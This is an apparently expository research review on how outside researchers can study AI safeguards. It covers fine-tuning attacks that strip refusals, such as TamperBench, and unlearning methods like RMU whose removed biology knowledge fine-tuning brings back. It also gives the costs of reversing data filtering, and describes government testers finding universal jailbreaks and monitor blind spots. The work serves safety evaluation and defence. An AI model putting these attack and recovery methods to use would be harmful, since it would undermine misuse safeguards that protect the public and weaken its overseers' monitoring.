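where e is the training effort, H is harmful capability, h is the level that counts as dangerous, U is general ability and U(0) is general ability before tampering. T is the lowest cost across all the modifications tried, so it can only fall as people try more of them. Suppose one step size undoes a safeguard after 50 training steps and another takes 400. A team that tried only the second would report the model as eight times more resistant than it is.

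To measure T properly, a researcher needs:

- their own training data, because many attacks differ mainly in what they teach the model;
- control of the loss function and the optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into changes to the weights;
- many runs, since nobody knows the most effective settings in advance;
- intermediate checkpoints, without which only the end of each curve is visible;
- a training set that the provider does not filter.

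### The scale of a full test

*TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 open-weight models of up to eight billion parameters from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families. Five were versions of Llama 3 8B that other teams had trained to resist attack. Two of the nine attacks fine-tune the model on harmless data, as a customer who accidentally weakens a safeguard might. Six fine-tune it on harmful data, and one alters its internal representations while it runs.

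An automated grader, StrongREJECT, scored answers to harmful prompts from 0 to 1 according to whether the model complied and how specific and convincing the answer was. The team measured general ability with 560 questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of knowledge and reasoning. It reported the highest harm score among runs in which the model lost no more than 10% of its original MMLU-Pro score. Without that limit, one attack cut Qwen3-8B's MMLU-Pro score from 59% to 18%, and a model that impaired might give an attacker little practical help.

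To test nine attacks on 21 models, a service would have to support at least 189 runs, one for each pair. Hossain and colleagues tried 40 settings for each pair, which makes 7,560 trials. Asking the model 560 questions after every trial produces more than 4.2 million answers, not counting those to the harmful prompts. Companies built commercial fine-tuning for customers who want one good model, while a researcher repeating this work would submit thousands of jobs meant to make models worse.

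At least one attack succeeded against each model, with a harm score above 0.74. The highest harm scores for models with seven to eight billion parameters and no added defences were between 0.86 and 0.90. The added defences helped little. Llama 3 8B averaged 0.85 under malicious attacks both with and without the CRL defence. Another defence, TAR, lowered the highest score by 0.12, but the defended model scored only about 18% on MMLU-Pro before any tampering, compared with about 45% for the original.

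Defences did better against a much weaker attack, limited to 64 training steps and very little harmful data. With tuned settings, a defence called Booster cut Qwen3-8B's harm score under this attack from 0.56 to 0.07. Against the full-strength attack, no defence kept the score below 0.82. A hosted service can cap how much its customers train a model, which nobody can do once the weights are public. A defence that fails on an open model might therefore still be useful on a hosted one.

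The benchmark covers general refusals, so it does not measure how much biology a tampered model knows. The team also did not study defences that keep knowledge out of a model. The 10% rule is noisy, because a model that scores 45% on 560 questions has a sampling error of about plus or minus four points, nearly as large as the permitted drop of 4.5 points. These problems hardly affect the main finding, because harm scores were high across all the model families. In a preliminary test, Llama 3 70B reached a harm score of 0.93 under an attack that took the 8B version to 0.83, so size alone does not seem to protect a model.

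### What the services offer

Developers of closed models have sold fine-tuning mainly to businesses that want to adapt a model to their own work. OpenAI, which offered both supervised training on examples and reinforcement learning, is closing its self-serve platform. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations*, organisations that had never fine-tuned a model could no longer create training jobs from 7 May 2026. The same restriction applied from 2 July to those that had not used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days, and it extends to all remaining customers from 6 January 2027. OpenAI still listed the closure after adding a guide to moving to GPT-6.

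The choice of models was already narrow. A user in the forum thread *OpenAI is winding down the fine-tuning API and platform* wrote that supervised fine-tuning was available only for GPT-4.1 models and reinforcement fine-tuning only for o4-mini. A forum post is weak evidence, but if this one is right, reinforcement fine-tuning will end even earlier, because OpenAI plans to shut down o4-mini on 23 October 2026. Its fine-tuned versions will be shut down too, so nobody will be able to repeat experiments on them.

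The closure makes OpenAI's closed models safer in one respect, since customers cannot tamper with a model that the company will not fine-tune for them. But a university group that wants to start a tampering study through the platform has already missed the deadline.

A researcher who can work with open-weight models has more choice. InfoQ's *Thinking Machines Releases Tinker API for Flexible Model Fine-Tuning* (2025) reported the launch of Tinker, a service from the American company Thinking Machines Lab that manages the hardware and leaves the training method to the user. Thinking Machines Lab's *Tinker* lists models from one billion to more than a trillion parameters. The researcher writes the training loop on an ordinary computer and sends each step to the company's machines. The researcher also decides when to update, sample from or save the model, so intermediate checkpoints are easy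 to get.

Tinker also accepts loss functions that the researcher writes, as Thinking Machines Lab's *Loss Functions* explains. The server sends back the logarithm of the probability that the model gave each token, and the researcher's computer works out how the loss changes with each of these values. The server then completes the gradient by the chain rule:

∂L/∂w = Σᵢ (∂L/∂ℓᵢ) × (∂ℓᵢ/∂w)

where L is the loss, w is a weight and ℓᵢ is the log-probability of token i. The researcher's code never reaches the server. This takes 1.5 times as much computation as a built-in loss and up to three times as long. The loss can depend only on token probabilities, however, so the method does not cover defences that train on a model's activations.

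Tinker is also limited to training adapters, using low-rank adaptation (LoRA). For a layer with 8,192 inputs and outputs, full fine-tuning changes about 67 million weights, while LoRA might train two thin matrices with about 524,000 weights in total (2 × 8,192 × 32). The restriction may matter little for refusals, since harmful LoRA averaged 0.81 and full fine-tuning 0.82 in the tests by Hossain and colleagues. But Tinker could not run their two full fine-tuning attacks or the attack that alters internal representations.

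Tampering experiments also depend on the company's permission. Thinking Machines Lab's *Service Terms of Use* require customers to follow an acceptable use policy and let the company review their data, remove it and suspend their access. A team planning to train a model on harmful answers would be wise to get written consent first. Thinking Machines Lab's *Safety Research Grant Program Terms & Conditions*, dated August 2026, offer up to $50,000 in Tinker credits, which would pay for 7,560 trials only if each cost less than about $6.60. Recipients need the company's written approval to publish work that uses its materials.

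Tinker lets users download the weights they have trained, so it is not structured access in the strict sense. Like NDIF, it depends on someone having published the model.

The developer of a closed model could let approved evaluators fine-tune it without screening their data. Charnock and colleagues warn that evaluators who can both fine-tune a model and examine its classifiers would learn things that could help an attacker if leaked. So far the arrangement is mostly a proposal, and Apollo Research was still requesting fine-tuning access, among other kinds, in 2026.

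### Why data screening gets in the way

A company that lets customers fine-tune a closed model has good reason to screen their training data, since enough harmful examples would remove the model's safeguards. Researchers who study tampering need the examples that the screen should reject, so they cannot start the experiment if the provider refuses the whole file.

If the provider removes only some of the examples without saying so, the experiment runs but produces a wrong result. Suppose a researcher uploads 1,000 harmful examples, the provider's screening removes 900, and the model stops refusing after training on the other 100. The researcher would report that it takes 1,000 examples to undo the safeguard, ten times the true figure.

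A researcher who tries to get harmful data past the screen is running a different experiment. Failure could mean that the model resisted the training or that the screen worked, and neither outcome gives a value for T. Providers need to know how well their screens work, and Hossain and colleagues cite studies that found screening imperfect. But a test of the screen needs its own design and the provider's agreement.

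Researchers can still use an ordinary screened service to test whether customers accidentally weaken refusals by training on harmless data. In the benchmark, Llama 3 8B's harm score averaged 0.35 after harmless fine-tuning and 0.85 after malicious fine-tuning. The first figure is useful to a provider with honest customers, but it would badly underestimate what a determined attacker could do.

The provider could turn off the screen for an approved project and keep the resulting model on its own servers. If the project only removed refusals, the model would be much like the helpful-only versions some evaluators already use, so the added danger would be small. Training that also improves the model's ability in biology is riskier, and a provider could reasonably require tighter controls.

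### Whether tampering tests predict other failures

Tampering tests may be worth running even on a closed model that customers cannot train, because they might reveal weaknesses to prompts that nobody has invented yet. *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che, Casper and colleagues, 2025) examines this possibility.

The team used eight unlearning methods to remove dual-use biology knowledge from Llama 3 8B and saved eight snapshots from each method. They added one model published by another group, for a total of 65. They attacked every model in 11 ways, five using prompts and six changing the weights or internal values, and measured how far each attack raised the model's score on WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice test of the removed knowledge.

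For each model, Che and colleagues compared the stronger of two fine-tuning attacks with the strongest of five prompt attacks. Fine-tuning did at least as well on 64 of the 65 models. The UK's AI Security Institute then contributed a private prompt attack that most of the team had not seen, and fine-tuning matched or beat it on 60 of the models. A fine-tuning test is therefore unlikely to underestimate what prompts could extract.

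The estimate can be so cautious that it is hard to use. Representation rerouting, an unlearning method, lowered the score to 26%. The best prompt attack raised it to 28%, and the best tampering attack raised it to 66%. A developer cannot tell from the 66% whether a better prompt would recover much of the knowledge or none of it.

Gentler tampering was more informative about which models were weak. Pruning and fine-tuning on harmless text tended to work best on models most vulnerable to prompt attacks, and this held for the private attack too. In one analysis using four attacks as predictors, including tampering results raised the correlation between predicted and actual worst-case prompt attacks from 0.77 to 0.83. Harmless fine-tuning is also the tampering test a screened service is most likely to allow, so outsiders might use it as a rough warning sign for a closed model.

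The 65 models provide less evidence than 65 independent models would, because 64 of them come from only eight training runs and all of them derive from one original model. Che and colleagues acknowledge that the results are not independent and do not treat their p-values as formal tests. They also tried nine models that differed in their refusal training. Fine-tuning again tended to work better than prompts, but nine models were too few to show a reliable correlation between its success and that of the five prompt attacks. The evidence that tampering predicts prompt attacks is therefore weakest for refusal training, the safeguard whose performance in a commercial model an outsider would most want to predict.

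### OpenAI's test of gpt-oss before release

A developer planning to publish a model's weights needs to know what a capable attacker could do with them. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI studied this before releasing gpt-oss-120b. The study assumed an attacker who had technical expertise, specialist data, strong training infrastructure and a computing budget of a million dollars or more, but could not build such a model from scratch. That budget is at least 20 times the largest Tinker research grant.

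The team used OpenAI's own reinforcement learning system to train one version to stop refusing and others to do as well as possible in biology or cybersecurity. For comparison, the team tested a helpful-only version of OpenAI's closed o3 model and three Chinese open-weight models: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking.

Refusals fell almost to zero with no loss of general ability. The biology version beat o3 by one point on one of the company's four biology tests and scored lower on the other three. It outscored the human expert baseline on long written questions about biological threats but was worse than experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols. In four other tests run with SecureBio, the fine-tuned models scored about the same as o3 on average, and roughly three to five points above DeepSeek's model with web browsing.

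OpenAI rates a model "High" in biology if it could meaningfully help novices create known biological threats, and the company had judged o3 below that level. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that even the fine-tuned gpt-oss did not reach High. Wallace and colleagues add that releasing gpt-oss might slightly increase the biological capability available in open models. Both findings contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish the weights.

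The claim that gpt-oss added little is better supported than the claim that it stayed below "High". Wallace and colleagues did not fine-tune the Chinese models or give them the same tools, so the comparison probably understates what an attacker could already do with them. But a better attack could raise gpt-oss's score and undermine the second claim. The team lists several possible weaknesses in its attack, including small training sets, simple tools and no further pretraining on the documents that OpenAI had filtered out. Like Özcan and colleagues, it also warns that small increases from successive releases could add up.

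SecureBio, an outside group, had some part in the test, but OpenAI kept the fine-tuned weights private and published only a general account of the training. Because gpt-oss is public, anyone can now fine-tune it and look for a worse result than OpenAI found. Finding one would show that OpenAI had underestimated the risk, but failing to find one would be weaker evidence that it had not, because few outsiders have OpenAI's data, software or budget. If several outside teams had been able to fine-tune the model on OpenAI's servers before release, they could have looked for a worse result while OpenAI could still decide not to release the model's weights.

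### Which questions a service can answer

| Question | Screened commercial service | Tinker | Unfiltered access for evaluators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do customers weaken refusals by accident? | Yes, while the service lasts | Yes, for open-weight models | Yes |
| How much harmful training undoes the refusals? | No | Yes, with LoRA, if the company permits the data | Yes |
| Do they survive full fine-tuning, pruning or merging? | No | Only after downloading the weights | Only if the provider supports these changes |
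| Could a well-funded attacker make an unreleased model dangerous? | No | No | Yes, with enough time and computing |

Researchers could answer most of these questions about a closed model through unfiltered fine-tuning on the provider's machines, with only the provider holding the weights. They would need to choose the settings, save checkpoints and run hundreds or thousands of trials. A provider could allow all of this, but the cost and the need for its permission are obstacles.

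A fine-tuning service provides better evidence that a safeguard is weak than that it is strong, because one successful tampering run by one approved team is enough to show weakness. Confidence in a safeguard's strength comes from many people attacking it in different ways over a long period and failing. A service that admits only a handful of evaluators for a few weeks would exclude most of those people.

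## Building and testing unlearning methods

A tampering test starts with an existing safeguard, but a researcher developing an unlearning method must first create one by changing the weights according to a rule that no provider has built into its service. The researcher then attacks the result, revises the rule and repeats the process. This work requires more from an access scheme than research on refusals or activations does, and some of it requires more than a copy of the weights.

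### A public stand-in for hazardous knowledge

Researchers who want to remove hazardous knowledge from a model need a way to measure it without spreading it. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) provides 4,157 multiple-choice questions on biology, cybersecurity and chemistry for this purpose. The questions in the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) cover knowledge closely related to hazardous knowledge, such as what a person would need to learn first. Specialists wrote them at a cost of more than $200,000, and at least two experts from different organisations checked each one.

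A low score suggests that a model lacks the knowledge needed to help with a weapon, but a high score is harder to interpret because a model may know separate facts and still be unable to combine them into a plan. To check the proxy, the team set aside 122 biology questions that it considered too sensitive to publish. Two models scored about as well on these private questions as on the public ones, both before and after unlearning. This is reasonable evidence for the proxy, though it comes from only two models.

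Anyone who can send prompts and see the probabilities of the answers can run the test. Researchers use the biology papers that accompany it as training text for unlearning, but they have to register before downloading them.

### How representation misdirection works

Li and colleagues also published an unlearning method, which they called CUT in the first version of their paper. Later studies usually use its successor, representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), as their baseline. Both methods use a "forget" set of texts on hazardous topics and a "retain" set of ordinary text. The researcher chooses one layer of the model and trains the model until that layer's activations become useless on the forget set but stay much the same on the retain set.

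RMU's loss has two terms:

L_forget = average over hazardous text of ‖a(x) − c·u‖²

L_retain = average over benign text of ‖a(x) − a₀(x)‖²

L = L_forget + α·L_retain

Here a(x) is the list of activations that the model being trained produces at the chosen layer, and a₀(x) is the list from the original model. The researcher chooses the vector u at random at the start and keeps it fixed. The number c sets the length of the target vector, and α sets the weight given to preserving ordinary behaviour. The double bars stand for the sum of the squared differences.

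Suppose the layer has only two activations and the target c·u is (6, 8). A hazardous sentence gives (3, 1) in the original model, so the forget loss is 3² + 7² = 58. Training moves the activations to (5, 7), which cuts the loss to 2, but the activations for a benign sentence drift from (2, 4) to (2, 5), which gives a retain loss of 1. With α = 1, the total loss is 3, so the drift adds little and can persist. With α = 100, the total is 102, higher than the initial 58, and the next training steps will undo the drift. After successful training, the later layers receive noise-like input for hazardous text and their usual input for other text.

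CUT differs mainly in its target. It compares the model's activations when a prompt describes it as a novice in a subject with those when the prompt describes it as an expert, and pushes in the novice's direction. The results in the first version of the paper belong to CUT:

| Model | WMDP biology, before and after | MMLU (general knowledge), before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 65.5% → 29.3% | 58.5% → 57.0% |
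| Yi-34B | 76.3% → 30.9% | 72.9% → 69.0% |

Random guessing scores 25%, so most of the measured knowledge seemed to be gone. Linear probes on the activations did only slightly better than chance. But the method also removed knowledge of introductory virology, which biology students and vaccine researchers need.

### What each step requires

To build and test one RMU model, a researcher goes through these steps:

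1. Load the original model and keep a frozen copy of it, or store its activations on the retain set.
2. Run both sets of text through the model in training and read the activations at the chosen layer.
3. Compute the loss from those activations, then its gradient with respect to the weights.
4. Update the weights. Li and colleagues found it enough to change the chosen layer and the two before it.
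5. Save the new weights, so that every later test starts from the same model.
6. Measure what the model has forgotten and retained, then try to bring the knowledge back.

The researcher repeats this for different layers and different values of c and α. Five choices of each produce 125 models, and running ten attacks on every model adds 1,250 training runs.

No existing remote service covers the whole sequence. Tinker lets researchers write their own losses, but only from token probabilities, so it cannot compute this loss. NDIF can return activations and gradients, but its users share a model whose weights stay fixed. The provider of a closed model could run every step on its own machines under the "de facto white-box" arrangement, but it would have to accept unfamiliar losses, store hundreds of altered copies of the model and let the researcher attack them.

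Methods that don't change the weights are much easier to host. *K-Bench* (2026) distinguishes weight-based unlearning from methods that intervene while the model runs, for example by editing its activations. *Don't Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning* (2025) uses the second kind, holding chosen features of a sparse autoencoder at set values. NDIF already supports such edits. However, *K-Bench* warns that these methods may suppress an answer without removing the knowledge behind it, and anyone who has the weights can run the model without the edit.

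Circuit breaking lies between the two. According to the 2025 preprint of *Deep Ignorance* by O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, it trains adapters at several layers. The loss scrambles the activations on harmful text and preserves them on benign text. A service like NDIF, which can already train a simple adapter around a frozen model, might be able to run circuit breaking.

In this field, outside researchers develop safeguards for closed models using models with open weights. Li and colleagues proposed unlearning mainly for closed models. The developer would remove the knowledge before offering the model to the public and give the original to approved users, such as virologists and red-teamers. Li and colleagues developed the method, however, on Zephyr and Yi, whose weights are public. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) still uses open-weight models, comparing a new method with RMU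 on Yi-34B and Llama 3 8B.

### Whether the knowledge comes back

Fine-tuning can show whether unlearned knowledge is still in a model's weights, provided that the training examples do not teach it again. To rule this out, Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, fine-tuned unlearned models on some of the supposedly removed facts and tested them on others that could not be guessed from the first group. Any improvement on the second group had to come from knowledge still in the weights.

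Deeb and Roger found that fine-tuning recovered 88% of the accuracy the models had before unlearning, so the methods of the time had mostly hidden the information rather than removed it. They also found that unlearning may look more robust when researchers first add the facts to a model by fine-tuning and then remove them. Planting harmless invented facts and unlearning them would be the obvious way to practice on a hosted service without hazardous text, but these tests may therefore overstate how robust a method is.

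Later work has reached broadly similar conclusions. The 2026 review by Casper and colleagues reports that fine-tuning has consistently undone state-of-the-art unlearning within dozens of steps. Defences that last longer tend to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency. The studies behind this finding run only to 2025, so a newer method might do better.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Preemptive LLM Unlearning Against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing*, attribute the failures to unlearning methods changing a model's current outputs without limiting how strongly its weights respond to further training. Two models can give identical answers and still differ greatly in how fast they learn a forbidden subject.

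In one experiment, researchers took a small model, Qwen3.5-2B, that had never seen certain facts about fictional authors. They applied four unlearning methods as a precaution, then fine-tuned the model on those facts. Scores for how much of the material the model could reproduce rose from 0.032 to 0.257 with the unlearning method RMU and from 0.112 to 0.326 with another, NPO.

Their alternative begins by training a disposable copy of the model on sample text from the forbidden subject and noting which internal units respond most. They then return to the original weights and push those units into a range where their gradients are close to zero, so later training has little gradient to use. In the team's tests on WMDP and the fictional authors, this resisted fine-tuning better than competing methods. Other teams still need to test the result. To support this research, a hosted service would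 have to let users branch from a model, discard the branch and return to the original model.

### Models that never learned the subject

A developer that cannot remove knowledge from a model can try to prevent the model from learning it in the first place. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2026) tested this by training several language models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens. One model was trained on unfiltered data. For the others, the team removed documents that contained at least two terms from a list of suspect words, in some cases after a second check by a classifier. The stricter filter removed 8.42% of the documents in the main phase of training.

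The filtered models scored at chance on fill-in questions about the removed subject and showed no measurable loss in other abilities. The team then fine-tuned them on biology papers related to that subject, for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens. Filtering resisted this fine-tuning for more than ten times as long as the best defences added after pretraining. Circuit breaking, one of those defences, quickly stopped working even when the team fine-tuned the model on harmless text.

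However, a filtered model can still use hazardous information that a person or search tool puts in the prompt. Circuit breaking helped prevent this, but none of the defences withstood an attack that combined fine-tuning with supplied documents.

Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, estimate that a fine-tuning run of ten thousand steps takes about ten hours on a rented processor and costs $50, and that reversing the safeguard would cost less than $100. They treat the run as enough to recover the lost performance, but O'Brien and colleagues say the models resisted the attack throughout. If O'Brien and colleagues are right, full recovery would cost more than the run did. The estimate also assumes that the attacker has suitable text and knows how to fine-tune a model. Even so, the attack used only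 about one token for every 1,800 in the original training.

Maiwald and colleagues ran a similar experiment on protein language models, which learn from protein sequences instead of sentences. These models could help someone design a dangerous pathogen, and their developers usually publish the weights. The team trained models at five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, with and without viral proteins in the training data. Filtering out viral proteins made the models worse at predicting viral sequences, with a larger effect in larger models, and hardly affected their performance on other proteins.

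Fine-tuning on the missing proteins then restored almost everything. This cost between $47 and $79 for the largest model. The exact figures are uncertain because the team trained each model only once and tested a single design, but even several times $79 would not be a serious barrier.

### Experiments that need control of training

Both studies depended on comparing models that differed only in their training data, which a researcher cannot do with a single downloaded model. For example, the open-weight DNA model Evo 2 was trained without the genomes of viruses that infect animals, plants and other eukaryotes. Scale AI, working with SecureBio and several universities, reported that harmful knowledge may persist in the model's hidden layers and that common techniques can recover it. But Maiwald and colleagues, discussing another fine-tuning study of Evo 2, point out that nobody knows how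 well the model would have done without the filter. Outsiders with a full copy of the weights can therefore show that an ability improves, but not what share of the loss from filtering they have reversed.

Making a twin means paying for another training run. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per parameter per token. Training a 3-billion-parameter model on the 315 billion tokens the protein study used would therefore take 5.7 × 10²¹ operations and cost nearly $19,000 at the prices Maiwald and colleagues assume. Training both a filtered and an unfiltered model would cost about $38,000, several hundred times the cost of the attack. No university could afford to train such a pair of models near the frontier.

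Developers can run these experiments on their own models. *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) describes how Anthropic used a classifier to remove information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from training data, then pretrained models on the rest. Accuracy on a test of harmful capabilities fell by 33% relative to a random-guessing baseline, and the models kept their useful abilities. An outside researcher who doubted the choice of filter would need Anthropic to train another model to test a different one.

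Publishing a set of matched models is one way to share the benefit of an expensive training run. O'Brien and colleagues released their models, including versions with circuit breaking, so anyone can try an unlearning method on the unfiltered model and compare the result with a model that never learned the subject.

Maiwald and colleagues withheld the weights, the filtered data and the fine-tuning code because their results show how easily the safeguard can be removed. Other teams can follow the published description, but they have to repeat the pretraining before they can try a different attack. Under structured access, the institutions behind the study could host the models and let approved researchers fine-tune them there, an option that neither public weights nor the present arrangement provides.

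### One training run, two models

Training a separate model for every combination of permitted subjects would be too expensive, so several teams have tried to confine hazardous knowledge to parts of a network that the developer can remove. An early attempt, *Gradient Routing* (2024), steered what a 0.7-billion-parameter model learned from virology-related words into a small, fixed set of units. After the team removed those units and retrained the model on virology text, its prediction error on hazardous material was still 0.182 higher than before, compared with 0.032 on general text.

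Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, developed the idea into a method called GRAM. It appears to be the modular training research that Amodei mentioned in July, since the team comes mainly from AE Studio and includes a researcher from Anthropic. GRAM adds several small modules to each layer, one per sensitive subject, beside a large core that is always on. The layer's output is

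h_out = E₁(h_in) + m₂E₂(h_in) + … + m_N E_N(h_in)

where h_in is the layer's input, E₁ is the core, the other E's are modules, and each m is 1 if the module is on and 0 if it is off.

When a training batch contains virology, the virology module is on and the other modules are off. Training always updates the virology module's weights, but updates the core's weights only some of the time, at a rate the developer sets. During ordinary batches, training occasionally switches on a random module so that the core learns to work with or without it. After training, the developer switches off a module to remove its subject.

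The team trained 800-million-parameter models with modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, which stood in for specialised code. In one training run, GRAM produced close equivalents of five filtered models, one for each permitted subject and one with none, which would have needed five separate runs. Each module can be on or off, so the same run gives 2⁴ = 16 possible versions.

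GRAM also worked better than filtering when labels were incomplete. With only half the data labelled, the GRAM model predicted a removed subject as well as an ordinary model 60% of the way through its training, compared with 85% for the filtered model. Filtering lets the core train on every unlabelled virology paper. In GRAM, a module that has begun to specialise in virology seems to absorb much of the content of those papers. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) found the same tendency with a related method.

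A provider could offer such a model remotely by keeping one copy in memory and setting the switches for each account. Virology would be off for the public and on for vetted virologists, while safeguard researchers would need access to both versions. Because the two versions share a core, any difference between their answers or activations comes from the virology module. This makes the comparison cleaner than one that uses a helpful-only model the developer trained differently. Researchers could also fine-tune the restricted version to measure how much training it needs to match the unrestricted one.

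This arrangement would also allow a compromise on open weights. Roland and colleagues suggest that developers could delete the sensitive modules before publishing a model. The developer could then host the complete version for approved researchers, while everyone else could attack the reduced version on their own hardware. The complete weights would still need protection, because anyone who stole them would also get the sensitive modules.

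The evidence does not yet justify releasing a dangerous model this way. In the robustness test, the team fine-tuned on about half a million tokens, roughly 1/600 of what O'Brien and colleagues used, and they describe this as a limited adversary. GRAM resisted this fine-tuning about as well as filtering did, while a conventional unlearning method lost most of its effect. The largest model had 5 billion parameters. The team also does not know whether instruction tuning, which nearly every commercial model undergoes, would weaken the separation.

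Researchers outside the large companies may not always need to pretrain a model to study removable knowledge. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) starts from an already trained mixture-of-experts model, in which a router sends each token to a few of many subnetworks called experts. Further training writes hazardous knowledge only into designated experts and lets it decay in the rest. The developer can then remove the designated experts. If the method proves robust, a team could do this research with downloaded weights or full remote access.

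### Whether tamper resistance is worth pursuing

These results raise the possibility that the goal of this work is unattainable. Casper and colleagues, who want more research on tamper resistance, say it is unclear whether anyone can build enough of it to meaningfully hinder misuse. Even if a model withstands thousands of steps, the attack might still take minutes and cost tens of dollars.

A safeguard also cannot make misuse cost more than training an equivalent model from scratch, because an attacker could do that instead. For the largest protein model, that training would cost about $19,000, as calculated above. Even a perfect safeguard on a model of that size would deter only people with little money, and it would deter fewer of them as computing became cheaper.

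The best reason for hope is that the cost of recovery rises with model size. In one of the protein comparisons, the cost rose at least ninefold from 150 million to 650 million parameters, and a further three to six times from 650 million to 3 billion. Maiwald and colleagues think it could plausibly become a substantial obstacle for much larger models. But two increases in size on one kind of model are a poor basis for predicting the cost at a trillion parameters, and only a developer with a very large budget could measure it at that size.

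Attackers also need data and skill. The protein study left out the cost of finding suitable sequences, which are mostly public. Restricting the most dangerous data might help, since the models did not learn a viral family well from related viruses when that family was missing from the data. But this data control would work only for material not already in circulation.

The objection is strongest against publishing a dangerous model and trusting its safeguards to hold. It is weaker for hosted models, where the provider controls fine-tuning and unlearning would still limit what an attacker could obtain with a successful jailbreak. Structured access to closed models would therefore be most useful for studying unlearning where it has a fair chance of working. For open models, the reason to continue studying unlearning is the chance of finding a much better method, and testing a claim to have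 found one would take many independent attackers.

The table compares what each form of access allows. "Full remote access" means the de facto white-box arrangement. This is still mostly a proposal for closed models, so the entries for it assume that a provider builds the service.

| Step | Tinker | NDIF | Full remote access | Downloaded weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score a model on WMDP | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
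| Read activations on hazardous and benign text | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Compute gradients of a loss on activations | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Suppress knowledge by editing activations | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Train the model's own weights with RMU and save them | No | Not shown | Yes | Yes |
| Fine-tune an unlearned model to see what returns | Adapters only, on models it hosts | Small adapters only | Yes | Yes |
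| Train a disposable copy, then return to the original | Adapters only | Not shown | Yes, if the provider stores copies | Yes |
| Compare with a twin that never saw the hazardous text | Only if the service hosts one | Only if the service hosts one | Only if the developer has trained one | Only if the developer has published one |
| Pretrain on filtered data or with removable modules | No | No | No, unless the provider also offers training runs | No |

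## Government institutes as testers with privileged access

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) test companies' models before release and already have much deeper access to closed models than ordinary customers do. For work on biological safeguards, companies have given them helpful-only model versions, unfinished classifiers and internal documents.

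### Agreements, models and feedback

The companies take part voluntarily. CAISI belongs to NIST, the US standards agency, and began as its AI Safety Institute. Nextgov's *OpenAI, Anthropic to collab with NIST on AI safety testing* (2024) reported the institute's first agreements, under which it would get access to OpenAI's and Anthropic's major new models before and after release and suggest safety improvements.

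In May 2026, CAISI signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, the new agreements cover evaluations before release and "targeted research", and the parties to the earlier agreements have renegotiated those. ExecutiveGov's *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* puts the number of evaluations at more than 40 and mentions models with reduced or removed safeguards.

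In a typical collaboration, the developer supplies one or more versions of a model, and the institute attacks or questions them and reports what it finds. The developer can then change the safeguards and send a new version. The AI Security Institute says it does this work to help governments understand AI's risks and developers make their systems more secure. NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* describes CAISI's task as protecting the private sector from AI security risks. Governments and developers are therefore the main audience for the results.

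A June 2026 US executive order asked companies to give the federal government access to their most advanced models up to 30 days before release. *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says* (Rozen, 2026) reported that the White House had settled the details of voluntary tests by August, and that these tests measure hacking ability. They add little to knowledge of biological safeguards.

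In September 2026, the Trump administration asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give Britain's AISI new models that American authorities had not yet reviewed, according to Bloomberg's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reported that AISI had already gone without Claude Mythos 5.1 but had tested GPT-6 Astra before release. The administration reversed its request in October, according to a Telegraph story cited in Reuters' *US reverses course on request that AI developers not share models*. Any research that depended on AISI's access would have faced a few weeks of uncertainty.

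### Biological safeguards at OpenAI and Anthropic

On 12 September 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each published an account of their work with the institutes. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how AISI began testing the biological safeguards of ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 in May 2025. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) covers both institutes' tests of its "constitutional classifiers", the filters on models such as Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. Both companies wanted the testers to look for universal jailbreaks, which defeat a safeguard across many requests.

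| What the testers received | AISI at OpenAI | AISI and CAISI at Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful-only versions | Yes | Yes |
| Prototype safeguards | Yes | Yes |
| Versions with some safeguards off | Yes, for selected parts | Yes, from no protection to full protection |
| Internal rules on harmful content | Yes | Yes |
| Reasoning traces of the safety monitors | Yes | Not listed |
| Classifier scores | Not listed | Yes |
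| Fine-tuning, activations or gradients | Not listed | Not listed |

The reasoning traces came from OpenAI's monitors, models that check conversations for misuse. Testers who can read these traces can see why a monitor missed something, while an ordinary user learns only that an answer got through. Anthropic's classifier scores are similarly useful because they show whether a small change to a prompt brought it closer to being blocked.

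AISI sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. OpenAI responded to some by changing the product, to others by fixing how it enforces its policies, and to others by retraining its classifiers. Tests of the complete product also exposed configuration faults that let harmful material pass without moderation. Testing the model alone would have missed these faults.

Anthropic's government testers found weaknesses both before and after release. The company patched some of them individually, and after one universal jailbreak it restructured the safeguards to address the whole class of weakness. Anthropic concludes that deeper access helps government testers find more sophisticated vulnerabilities. This is plausible, but the company did not compare these testers with a similar team that had only ordinary access.

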